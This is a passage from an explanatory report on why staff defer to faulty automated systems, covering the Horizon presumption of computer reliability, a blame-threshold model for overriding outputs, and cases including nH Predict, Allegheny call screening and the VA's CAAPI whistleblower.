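The Post Office's claims about Horizon succeeded in court partly because of the presumption of computer reliability, under which courts in England and Wales assume that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it did not.

The law used to require the opposite. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it unless someone showed two things, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025):

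- that there were no reasonable grounds to think the document inaccurate because of improper use of the computer
- that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document's production or accuracy

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Parliament did so in 1999, and courts have applied the presumption since 2000. According to the Law Gazette, one argument for repeal was that sound prosecutions might fail simply because the evidence did not meet the section's "technical requirements". The Post Office was among those who wanted the change, and Arbuthnot says it asked for repeal to make its own prosecutions easier. By the Law Gazette's count, more than 900 postmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015.

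#### Why a defendant can't easily rebut it

The presumption is weak in theory but hard to rebut in practice. The Ministry of Justice explains that if a defendant can show the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on the evidence must then prove that it was. The postmaster with the £2,000 shortfall knows that she didn't take the money, but the record of the duplicated deposit is in the supplier's error logs. She may have to give a reason for suspecting a fault before she can get those logs, even though they would contain the best reason she could give.

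Prosecutors have a duty to disclose material that could help the defence, but this protects an accused subpostmistress only if the prosecutor looks for it. The Post Office was both the prosecutor and the supposed victim. The subpostmistress could also see only her own branch's accounts. Dozens of other branches may have had the same unexplained shortfall that month, but only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see the figures for all of them.

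As with flags for benefit fraud, a large share of accusations can be false even when the software rarely makes errors. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and a bug creates a large false shortfall in one balance in 2,000, or 60 a year. If 40 postmasters a year steal enough to show up in the accounts, 60 of the 100 large shortfalls are false. An expert could still truthfully tell the jury that the software is right 99.95% of the time.

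Courts' own software has faults too. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, it emerged in August 2025 that officials had covered up a bug in the IT of the courts service for England and Wales. The bug had caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost.

#### How much did the rule matter?

The presumption's part in the Horizon convictions is less clear than campaigners often suggest. The journalist Nick Wallis, who has covered the scandal for years, writes in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody ever quoted it in a case involving a postmaster. It could still have had an effect, since a lawyer who knows the court will assume the computer worked may never raise the point. But it might also have gone unmentioned because judges and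 lawyers simply found it hard to believe that a computer had recorded a debt that didn't exist.

Some evidence supports this second explanation. Beamish described a postmistress in Northumberland whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. He also described June Tooby, who told a judge that Capture was wrong and explained why, but the judge "dismissed" her out of hand. Two cases told by a campaigner can't show how often section 69 protected people. They do suggest that the old test did not always protect people, and that restoring it would not be enough if judges still treated such a defence as far-fetched.

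#### The case for keeping some presumption

Successive ministers have defended the rule on practical grounds. Viscount Camrose said in April 2024 that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. His successor, Baroness Jones, gave almost the same answer that December. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, quoted both in a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026) and replied that such widely used evidence can't remain "above the law".

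The ministers' concern about the old wording is reasonable. If Parliament restored section 69 unchanged, the section could cover every text message, email and social media post in a fraud or rape case. Prosecutors would have to prove that each device had been working properly, even when nobody disputed this, and victims would wait longer for trials. The section also applied to "any proceedings" and made no exception for defendants, so it could have excluded phone records that supported an alibi.

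The argument is much weaker against a narrower rule, such as the one the Ministry of Justice proposed in its call for evidence. That rule would cover only material that software generates, such as Horizon's balances or the results of fraud-detection programs. It would exclude material that a device just captures or records, including messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. The distinction is imperfect, since a breathalyser also calculates a result, but it would separate most routine evidence from the kind used to convict the postmasters.

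Courts in some other countries operate under stricter rules for digital evidence. In a debate on 10 March 2026, reported by Parallel Parliament, Arbuthnot described a letter from a minister which said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. In Germany, systems must meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication.

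#### Reform since the call for evidence

The call for evidence ran from 21 January 2025 to that April. BCS, the professional body for IT, responded that the presumption was "increasingly unfit", according to Computer Weekly. Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who has long sought reform, wanted experts to write and maintain a code of practice for judges and lawyers. Computer Weekly also reports that the judge in the Horizon trial sees no simple replacement for the current rules.

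By February 2026 the government had not said what it would do. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, then proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill to restore section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. The minister, Baroness Levitt, said the government was evaluating the Law Society's idea of a system of assurances about software, and blamed the delay on a lack of "bandwidth". Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

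In March she returned with a better proposal. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This deals with most of the ministers' worry about delay, because an undisputed text message would need no proof of reliability, while the prosecution would have to show that a disputed Horizon balance was reliable.

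Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, after talks with Levitt. Arbuthnot had left a meeting with the impression that Levitt was determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. He accepted that this might be right, but said it would leave in place the "absurdity" of presuming computers reliable. He also asked for matching changes to the civil rules, which matter because the Post Office pursued many postmasters for money without prosecuting them.

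Procedural rules could still help a lot, for instance by making prosecutors hand over error logs early. Kidron asked in the March debate how anyone could contest a fault without proper access to the system, and a disclosure rule would directly address that problem. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made on 29 June, dealt with matters such as arrest warrants and sentencing hearings, but did not amend the parts of the rules on expert evidence or hearsay, where changes on computer evidence would most naturally go.

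#### A correctly working AI can still be wrong

The presumption that a computer was operating correctly fits machine-learning models even less well than it fitted Horizon. A defendant who finds a bug in accounting software has shown that the computer was not operating correctly. But a face-recognition system can match an innocent person to a suspect's photo while operating as designed, because its developers expect some false matches. The defendant may then have no malfunction to find.

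Probable Futures, an academic group that responded to the call for evidence, argued that prosecutors should acknowledge that errors in probabilistic technology are evidence that can help the defence. It also wanted developers and prosecutors to bear the burden of proving that a system is reliable. For an AI system, they would have to tell the court how often it is wrong in cases like the defendant's, which they could do only if someone had measured that error rate.

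## Why following the output is safer for the employee than overriding it

An employee can correctly suspect that an output is wrong and still have good reason to follow it, because she expects rejecting it to cause her more trouble than going along with it. This differs from automation bias, in which people trust the output too much. Training her to spot errors won't help much, because she has already noticed the error.

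### How certain an employee has to be

Suppose a caseworker thinks that an output has a probability p of being wrong. Her choice also depends on three costs, all measured in the same units of trouble for her:

- F is the blame she can expect if she follows an output that is wrong.
- V is the blame she can expect if she overrides an output that is right.
- c is the effort of overriding, such as writing a justification or finding a supervisor, which she has to make whether or not she is right.

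If she follows the output, her expected cost is pF. If she overrides it, she has a probability of 1 − p of being mistaken, so her expected cost is (1 − p)V + c. Overriding is better for her only if

pF > (1 − p)V + c

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p(F + V) > V + c, or

p > (V + c) / (F + V)

With F = 1, V = 2 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 2.5 ÷ 3, so she will override only if she is more than 83% certain that the output is wrong.

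V can be larger than F even if her managers consider the two mistakes equally bad, because expected blame also depends on the chance that anyone finds out. An override has her name on it. A wrong decision that follows the system looks like every other decision in the file, and may never be discovered unless the claimant appeals. If managers consider the mistakes equally bad but discover mistaken overrides twice as often as mistaken decisions to follow the system, V will be twice F.

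The threshold that best serves the public is much lower. Suppose that wrongly following the output does nine times as much harm as wrongly overriding it, as when a false fraud finding takes away a family's income and a mistaken override costs the agency a small overpayment. If we ignore effort, the caseworker should override when 9p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 10%. When p is between 10% and 83%, following the output is safer for her but worse for the public.

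| Situation | F | V | c | Certainty needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 83% |
| Overriding takes no effort | 1 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Both mistakes bring equal blame | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Equal blame and no effort | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Half as many wrong decisions come to light | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Blame in proportion to harm, no effort | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10% |

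Treating both mistakes alike and making overrides effortless lowers the threshold only to 50%, which is still far too high if the harms are so unequal. Once c is as large as F, the employee has no selfish reason to override, even when she is certain the output is wrong.

In the made-up benefits agency from the first section, about 70% of the system's fraud flags were false. A caseworker who knew only that figure would put the chance that any given flag was false at about 70%. This is below the 83% she would need to override it, so she would follow every flag.

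The numbers are invented. Real employees also have consciences and professional pride, so some will override at 30% and accept the consequences. But if an organisation relies on such people, its safeguard depends on their willingness to act against their own interests.

### Radiologists in front of a mock jury

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues tested how people assign blame. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical malpractice cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest.

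The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either did or did not learn how often the AI made mistakes.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if the AI had found it. When the AI had missed it too, its agreement gave the radiologist little protection, according to the medical podcast Code & Cure.

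These results roughly correspond to V and F. A radiologist who disagreed with the AI overrode a correct output, and one who agreed followed a wrong output. The radiologist's mistake was the same in both versions, but the jurors blamed the override more. That may be fair, since someone who dismisses a correct warning has had an extra chance to get the answer right. Still, a radiologist who expects to face such a jury has a reason to defer to the AI when in doubt.

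Jurors in the experiment also blamed radiologists who followed a wrong output, so it doesn't show that following one is safe. The experiment also covered only missed abnormalities. A radiologist who accepts an AI's false alarm may order an unnecessary test, which is less likely to end in court than a missed abnormality, so fear of lawsuits probably discourages overriding alarms more than overriding all-clears.

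Cheng and Shroff (2025) also note in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* that jurors were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates. If jurors know that a tool raises many false alarms, they can see why a competent radiologist might dismiss one. Measuring the error rate can therefore protect employees as well as patients, and a hospital that has never measured it leaves its radiologists without that defence.

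The radiologist's working method also affects how people judge liability. In the team's follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a hypothetical case that the team had used before. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and still reached the same wrong conclusion. A second review can therefore protect the radiologist in court without helping the patient, and the extra time costs money.

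### Nurses who need permission to disagree

Hospital rules can raise the effort of overriding. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, was sure that a sepsis alert for one of her patients was wrong because it had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises her account to the Wall Street Journal, reports that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol for flagged patients. She needed a physician's approval to depart from it. On a busy ward, c then includes finding a doctor and persuading them.

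Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a hospital nurse in Nevada, refused to follow such an alert while helping out in the emergency department. The alert flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure for sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart refused because he had noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so the fluids could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused again. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

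The hospital declined to discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. Hart's refusal worked partly because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

There is a good case for protocols that staff can't easily ignore. Sepsis can kill quickly, so a patient may die if a nurse dismisses a correct alert, while a false alert may lead only to an unnecessary blood test. If wrongly ignoring an alert does nine times as much harm as wrongly following it, nurses should follow the alert unless they are more than 90% sure that it is false. In the tests of Epic's newer sepsis model, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. By that rule, a nurse with no other information should order the blood test even though the alert is probably false.

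That reasoning fails when the protocol requires something dangerous. Giving a large volume of fluid to a patient with failing kidneys might do as much harm as missing sepsis, which would lower the threshold to about 50%. Hart had also seen evidence that the alert apparently did not take into account. A rule that requires the same obedience for a blood test and a risky treatment will be wrong for at least one of them.

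Other rules let staff disagree with an alert but not ignore it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimated in comments to Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false alarms. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate each one, which took them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente said that care teams still make the decisions and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its systems.

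UC Davis handled another tool better. In 2023, it introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe said the alerts were vague, and that she and other nurses felt they were seen as resistant to technology when they asked questions. But the hospital ran the sensors alongside its existing monitors, and it stopped using the sensors after about a year because the alerts offered no clear advantage. According to Beebe, nurses were noticing deterioration in the sickest patients much sooner than the sensors did. The hospital could learn this because nurses had kept watching patients as usual.

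### nH Predict and the 1% target

The best-documented dispute over staff discretion concerns nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long patients will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It compares each patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of about six million earlier patients. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which manages such care for private Medicare plans. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

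Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health-news outlet, investigated the tool in 2023 in a series reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. The algorithm predicted that one patient, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, although her notes showed that she was in severe pain and could not dress or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

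#### What the staff reported

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Former employees said case managers who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One former employee, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for failing to meet performance goals.

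If the target applied to all of a case manager's patients combined, 1,000 projected days would leave room for only 10 extra days. A single patient could exceed that. A group representing nursing homes described one who the algorithm predicted would leave after 13.2 days but who needed intravenous medicine for about 16 days longer.

Such a target is harsher than the costs in the rule above. There, the caseworker risks the blame V only if her override turns out to be mistaken. A case manager with a length-of-stay target has to accept V every time she extends a stay, because the extra days count against her even if the patient needs them. Her cost of overriding becomes V + c, so she will override only if

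p > (V + c) / F

With the same numbers as before, the right-hand side is 2.5. No probability can exceed 1, so she would follow the algorithm even if she knew it was wrong.

Several former employees told the reporters that the algorithm was useful for understanding what patients were likely to need, but they objected that managers had turned its forecast into a deadline. Their account fits the evidence better than the idea that nH Predict was a uniquely bad model, because even an accurate forecast of the average stay will be too short for the many patients who need longer.

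#### What UnitedHealth says

UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers say that naviHealth's care coordinators, of whom there are about 2,000, can approve care, but that only physicians, of whom there are about 122, can deny it. A coordinator who is unsure whether care is necessary refers the case to one of these physicians. According to the company, the physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

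As written, this arrangement is sensible because it makes extending care easier than stopping it. A target like the one Ross and Herman describe would reverse that incentive without changing anyone's formal powers.

UnitedHealth Group also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, though the company says they make the final choice using their clinical judgement. The tool can therefore affect when a patient faces a possible denial, even if no physician looks at its forecast.

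Accounts also conflict on whether the physicians provided an independent check. In 2021, staff complained that one physician kept rejecting recommendations for continued care, including for patients on intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", according to internal communications seen by Ross and Herman. A naviHealth manager said the company was not aware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document in a case.

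#### The 90% figure and the denial rate

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

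The alleged 90% figure covers only the few denials that patients appealed, so it isn't an error rate for all denials, though news reports and social media posts often call it one. If the allegation is true, the figures still matter for the employee's choice, because a wrong denial would so rarely lead to a successful appeal that F would be close to zero, while every extra day of care would show up in her performance figures.

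*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to Healthcare Dive. The company began using naviHealth's services in July 2019, but the timing alone can't show that nH Predict caused the increase. The figures also cover requests for approval before care begins, while the 1% target concerned patients already in nursing homes.

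Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* reports that by December 2022, UnitedHealthcare had a group working on how machine learning could predict which denials patients would appeal and win. An insurer could use such predictions to correct bad denials early, or to find denials it could safely leave in place. The public evidence doesn't show which purpose the company had in mind.

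#### The lawsuit in 2026

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue. The insurer's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the main question is whether it kept that promise.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March requires UnitedHealth to hand over much more evidence than it had offered. This includes documents about performance evaluations, pay and discipline for care coordinators and physicians since November 2017, and about the company's internal AI Review Board. Those records could show whether staff were penalized for departing from the nH Predict algorithm. The court did not require the company to disclose the algorithm's source code or data, and it did not decide whether the algorithm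 determines coverage.

No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. In August, UnitedHealth was trying to add a new defence, which the plaintiffs opposed as too late (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). Under Elkins's (2026) *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after it began.

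### The moral crumple zone

Employees who follow a wrong output don't always escape blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest an automated system is blamed for a failure they had little control over. Blaming that person protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

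The reviewer in the staffing example, who has 2.25 minutes per case, is in this position. Her name is on the decision, so the agency can blame her when it proves wrong, even though she did not choose the system or the caseload and did not have time to check the file properly.

Choroszewicz found similar conditions among people testing generative AI assistants. Her 2026 study draws on two and a half years of fieldwork in two Finnish organisations and follows three assistants used for administrative and frontline work. The organisations assumed that users would oversee the tools and accept liability for the results. But the tools were immature, and testers had to learn by trial and error while seeing little of how developers had built the tools. The tools' mistakes were also persuasive, so users had to stay constantly vigilant.

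Choroszewicz concludes that the testers' accountability did not match their control, and that their position tended to shield the tools from wider scrutiny. If an organisation records each failure as a user's failure to check, it will collect evidence about careless users and very little about the tool. The study covers only three tools in two organisations, so it can't establish how common this is, but unlike most of the other evidence on overrides, it includes generative AI.

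Increasing the blame for following a wrong output (F) appeals to managers because it lowers the threshold for overriding. If F rises from 1 to 4 while the other values stay the same, the threshold falls from 83% to 42%. But this only helps if the employee can tell which outputs are likely to be wrong. If she lacks the time or information to estimate p, the extra blame makes her job riskier without improving her decisions.

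### Call screeners who overrode a faulty score

Staff do sometimes override a system successfully, as call screeners did at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The screeners decide whether the county should investigate a report of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using statistical models trained on past cases. If a child's risk of removal from home scored 18 or higher, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

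A glitch then caused some database queries to return zeros instead of details of a family's history, so the tool showed some scores that were too low and others that were too high. Most were still close to the correct score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the screeners had done, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

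The screeners were paying attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they sent 58% of the reports that it would have labelled mandatory for investigation, and afterwards they sent 71%. But they didn't follow it blindly:

- When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15 that was too low, screeners sent almost 60% of the reports for investigation, compared with about 30% of other reports with scores in that range.
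- When the tool labelled a report mandatory, they sent 66% for investigation. The figure fell to 57% for reports that had received the label only because of the glitch.

Investigators' later decisions suggest that the screeners were right about many of the low scores. When screeners sent reports with scores of 11 to 15 for investigation, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the others.

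The screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They still sent more than half of the wrongly labelled reports for investigation, though some of these may have deserved it for reasons the score did not reflect. Outside the highest range, they showed no clear tendency to correct these errors.

The override rule may partly explain this difference. A screener who thought a score was too low could order an investigation without asking anyone, but closing a mandatory report needed a supervisor's approval and could bring severe blame if the child was later hurt. The glitch may also have contributed, because a screener who sees a family's long history in the records can easily tell that a low score leaves something out.

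De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test what made these overrides possible, but after talking to county staff they suggested several likely reasons. The screeners heard what the caller had reported and had the access and time to examine the original records, so they didn't depend on the faulty information behind the score. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, which may not be true of people hired later.

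Screeners were also able to disagree with the score in practice. The county did not expect them to follow every score, and they closed about a third of the reports labelled mandatory, even though this required a supervisor's approval. Such a requirement does not necessarily prevent overrides if supervisors readily approve them.

Staff in the other cases lacked at least one of these advantages. The temporary workers at HMRC had neither the employment check nor the experience of the staff who had run the pilot. Case managers at naviHealth had clinical training and access to patients' records, but if the former employees' accounts are accurate, using them freely would have put their jobs at risk.

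Even in Allegheny County, the screeners corrected individual cases without discovering the glitch. The tool showed them only a score, not the information behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have noticed the glitch if they had seen that information, though they might also have trusted it and stopped checking the original records.

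## How warnings fail to reach someone who can stop the system

Unlike the Allegheny screeners, an employee may realise that a whole system is unreliable. She usually can't stop it herself, so she has to get her evidence to someone who can. She may decide to keep quiet, or a manager may tone down her warning or set it aside. Even if the warning reaches the right person, it may not change their mind.

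### The mum effect and organisational silence

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser coined the term "mum effect" in 1970 for people's reluctance to pass on bad news. In their experiments, people who had to tell a stranger to phone home were more willing to mention good news than bad, even though they had not caused the bad news and would not suffer for reporting it. An employee who reports a faulty system takes a greater risk, because the report may embarrass the manager who chose the system.

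Mark Keil, an information-systems researcher, and various colleagues studied the mum effect in software projects, often through role-playing experiments. Participants read about a troubled project, imagined working on it, and said whether they would report the problem. Different groups read slightly different versions. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) varied how much damage would follow from silence, and asked about reporting both inside and outside the organisation. *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* tested whether people were more or less willing to report when an outside vendor was at fault or when time was short.

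Several of these studies start from a three-step model of whistle-blowing, in which a person judges whether someone ought to report the problem, then whether she is responsible for reporting it, and finally whether she is willing to. The vendor experiment supported the basic model, but a replication by Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, found weak links in it. Participants who thought a project riskier were not necessarily more likely to say that someone ought to report its status, and seeing wrongdoing did not significantly increase their sense that they were responsible for reporting it. If the same is true at work, an employee can understand how dangerous a system is and still not think it is her job to say so.

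Some IT auditors have told interviewers that they said nothing about projects they knew to be in serious trouble, even though their job is to report such problems. Others spoke up and management ignored them, and some of these auditors suffered serious consequences. But many described warnings that led managers to regain control of the project, cut its funding or end it.

Researchers call a manager's failure to act on bad news the "deaf effect". In the role-playing experiment in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), decision-makers were willing to pull back from a project when they considered the warning relevant. The reporter's credibility reasonably affected how relevant they found the warning, but the reporter's gender also biased their judgment.

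In their 2000 theory of organisational silence, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken put more of the blame on organisations. Managers who fear criticism, or who assume that they know best and that staff are self-interested, tend to centralise decisions and give staff few ways to raise criticism. Employees then conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous, and new recruits learn this from them. Park and Keil's *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* tested this theory with an experiment on how three conditions create a climate of silence: an organisation's structures and policies, its managers' practices, and demographic differences between employees and top managers.

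Nobody in these role-playing experiments could lose a job or a friend by speaking up, so participants probably overstate how readily they would do so in a real workplace. The experiments are more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how many real warnings get lost.

### How layers of management lose a warning

An organisation can lose most of its warnings even if most of its managers are conscientious. Suppose a valid warning has to pass through five layers of management, and each layer passes it on 70% of the time. The chance that it reaches the top is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With two layers, the chance is 49%.

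The multiplication assumes that each manager decides independently. If some warnings are so convincing that everyone passes them on, more than 17% will arrive. But managers may share a reason to hold a warning back, such as a launch date that all their bonuses depend on. If each manager then passes on only 50% of warnings, about 3% get through five layers.

Organisations often respond to lost warnings by adding another route, such as a hotline or a risk committee. Three separate routes of five layers each would give at least one report a 42% chance of arriving (1 − 0.832³). If the three routes have different first layers but then run through the same four managers, who treat the reports as a single issue, the chance falls to 23%. At least one report will almost certainly get past its first layer (97%), but the four managers will pass the issue on only 24% of the time. Adding more hotlines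 at the bottom could therefore never raise the overall chance above 24%. Adding a separate two-layer route to the original five-layer one would raise it to 58%.

Removing layers also lets more trivial concerns through, because managers filter those out too. Suppose staff raise 1,000 concerns a year, of which 10 are serious, and each layer passes on 70% of the serious ones and 30% of the rest. After five layers, the system's owner receives about two serious concerns and two trivial ones. After two layers, she receives about five serious concerns and 89 trivial ones, and may stop reading them carefully.

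### CAAPI: a warning that arrived and cost the adviser his job

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a machine-learning tool called the Claims Attributes Application Programming Interface (CAAPI) to sort disability claims. Veterans describe their conditions in ordinary words, such as "ringing in the ear", and CAAPI automatically translated each description into the official category a claim needs before it can proceed. CAAPI did not decide who received benefits, but a delay in processing made veterans wait longer for a decision.

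#### What the VA counted

Officials described automatic sorting as a success. Zachary Goldfine, the VA's deputy chief technology officer for benefits, told Federal News Network that the number of successfully automated claims had tripled almost overnight and that the VA had saved millions of dollars. GSA's success story *Using AI to reduce Veteran wait time for benefits claims* reports a 24-fold increase, 400,000 claims and $1.5 million saved in labour. GSA, the federal agency that runs the fellowship behind the tool, uses another name for it, but the developer and the savings match CAAPI's.

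Those savings come to less than $4 a claim. The figures also describe how many claims the tool handled and how much clerical work it replaced, and both can be high even if veterans don't get decisions any sooner.

#### What the adviser found

In October 2020 Babatunde Oguntade joined the VA as a Presidential Innovation Fellow, under a programme that places outside technologists in federal agencies. GovForum describes his background as including process engineering and fraud detection. His task was to shorten the wait for decisions. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) reports that the VA had promoted CAAPI as cutting that wait by three to five days. Oguntade concluded that the claimed gains "were not tethered to the truth" and told his supervisor in March 2021. He then analysed 716,000 claims and found that CAAPI slowed claims by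 five days on average, and complicated claims by nine weeks.

GSA's *Developing a Data-Driven Roadmap* (2021) is probably Oguntade's account of this work. The post is unsigned, but the writer's role as a fellow at the VA and the average delay both match. It compares claims that the VA received and closed between January 2020 and January 2021.

| Average per claim | Set up by CAAPI | Set up by hand |
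|---|---|---|
| Days to enter the claim in the system | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Conditions claimed | 9 | 11 |
| Share of listed conditions that staff did not later remove | 84% | 84% |
| Days until staff last changed the list of conditions | 62 | 55 |
| Days from receipt to decision | 88.2 | 83.0 |

CAAPI saved a few hours at the stage it automated, but its claims took 5.2 days longer overall. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Waiting times had a standard deviation of about 72 days, but even with only 10,000 claims in each group, a 5.2-day gap would be about five times its standard error.

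The comparison does not prove that CAAPI caused the delay, because claims were not assigned to it at random. Its claims may have differed from the others in ways the analysis missed, although they contained fewer conditions, which should have made them easier. The fellow attributed the delay to "possible operational inefficiencies" later in the process. Oguntade said the tool "was giving wrong predictions", but the table shows that staff removed no more of its entries than of those made by hand.

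The promised gain looks doubtful even without that comparison. The fellow estimated that entering every claim instantly would have shortened the total wait by only 2.6 days, less than the three to five days the VA had advertised. The promise may have been more realistic when the tool was new and the backlog of claims waiting to be entered was longer.

#### Relaunch, removal and withdrawal

Santiago reports that in April 2021 the VA approved a blog post by Oguntade about the problems. The VA then repackaged CAAPI as a new version "without any modification to the classifier" and put it back into use. According to GSA's post, the new version would add more information when it set up a claim and might therefore be faster. The idea was reasonable to test, but the VA tested it on veterans' actual claims.

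Oguntade took his concerns to the chief technology officer in May. By July the VA had withdrawn the tool, on the grounds that its model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times". The chief technology officer had recommended ending Oguntade's contract one day before the withdrawal. The VA removed him on 7 July with a performance rating of "Fully Successful". Santiago does not date the withdrawal, so Oguntade may have left shortly before or after it.

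The warning therefore had a short route to the chief technology officer, who received it about two months after Oguntade first raised it. In its stated reason, the VA even conceded his point that the tool had no benefit, though not that it did harm. But any colleague who noticed a fault in the next tool had now seen what happened to Oguntade, who reported this one. Staff still raise such faults, however. Five years later, Robles reported that complaints about the VA's current claims tools had surfaced through a member of Congress.

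#### The ruling of September 2026

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, dismissed Oguntade's whistleblower appeal for lack of jurisdiction. On 22 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that dismissal in *Oguntade v. MSPB*. It held that his disclosures were "detailed and facially well-supported", and that using an unmodified tool on live claims could plausibly be an error so serious that it was "not debatable among reasonable people". The VA processes more than 1.5 million claims a year.

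The court decided only that his allegations were enough for the board to hear the case. It did not find that CAAPI delayed claims or that the VA removed him for saying so.

A concurring opinion observed that the VA "appears to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns. It also warned that the ruling should not discourage the VA from experimenting with ways to reduce its backlog. That concern is fair, since an agency that can be sued over every disappointing tool may stop trying new ones. But Oguntade had supplied the result of the experiment, and relaunching the same classifier made sense only if the VA had a reason to think that result was wrong.

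### A Dutch legal memo that stopped below the top

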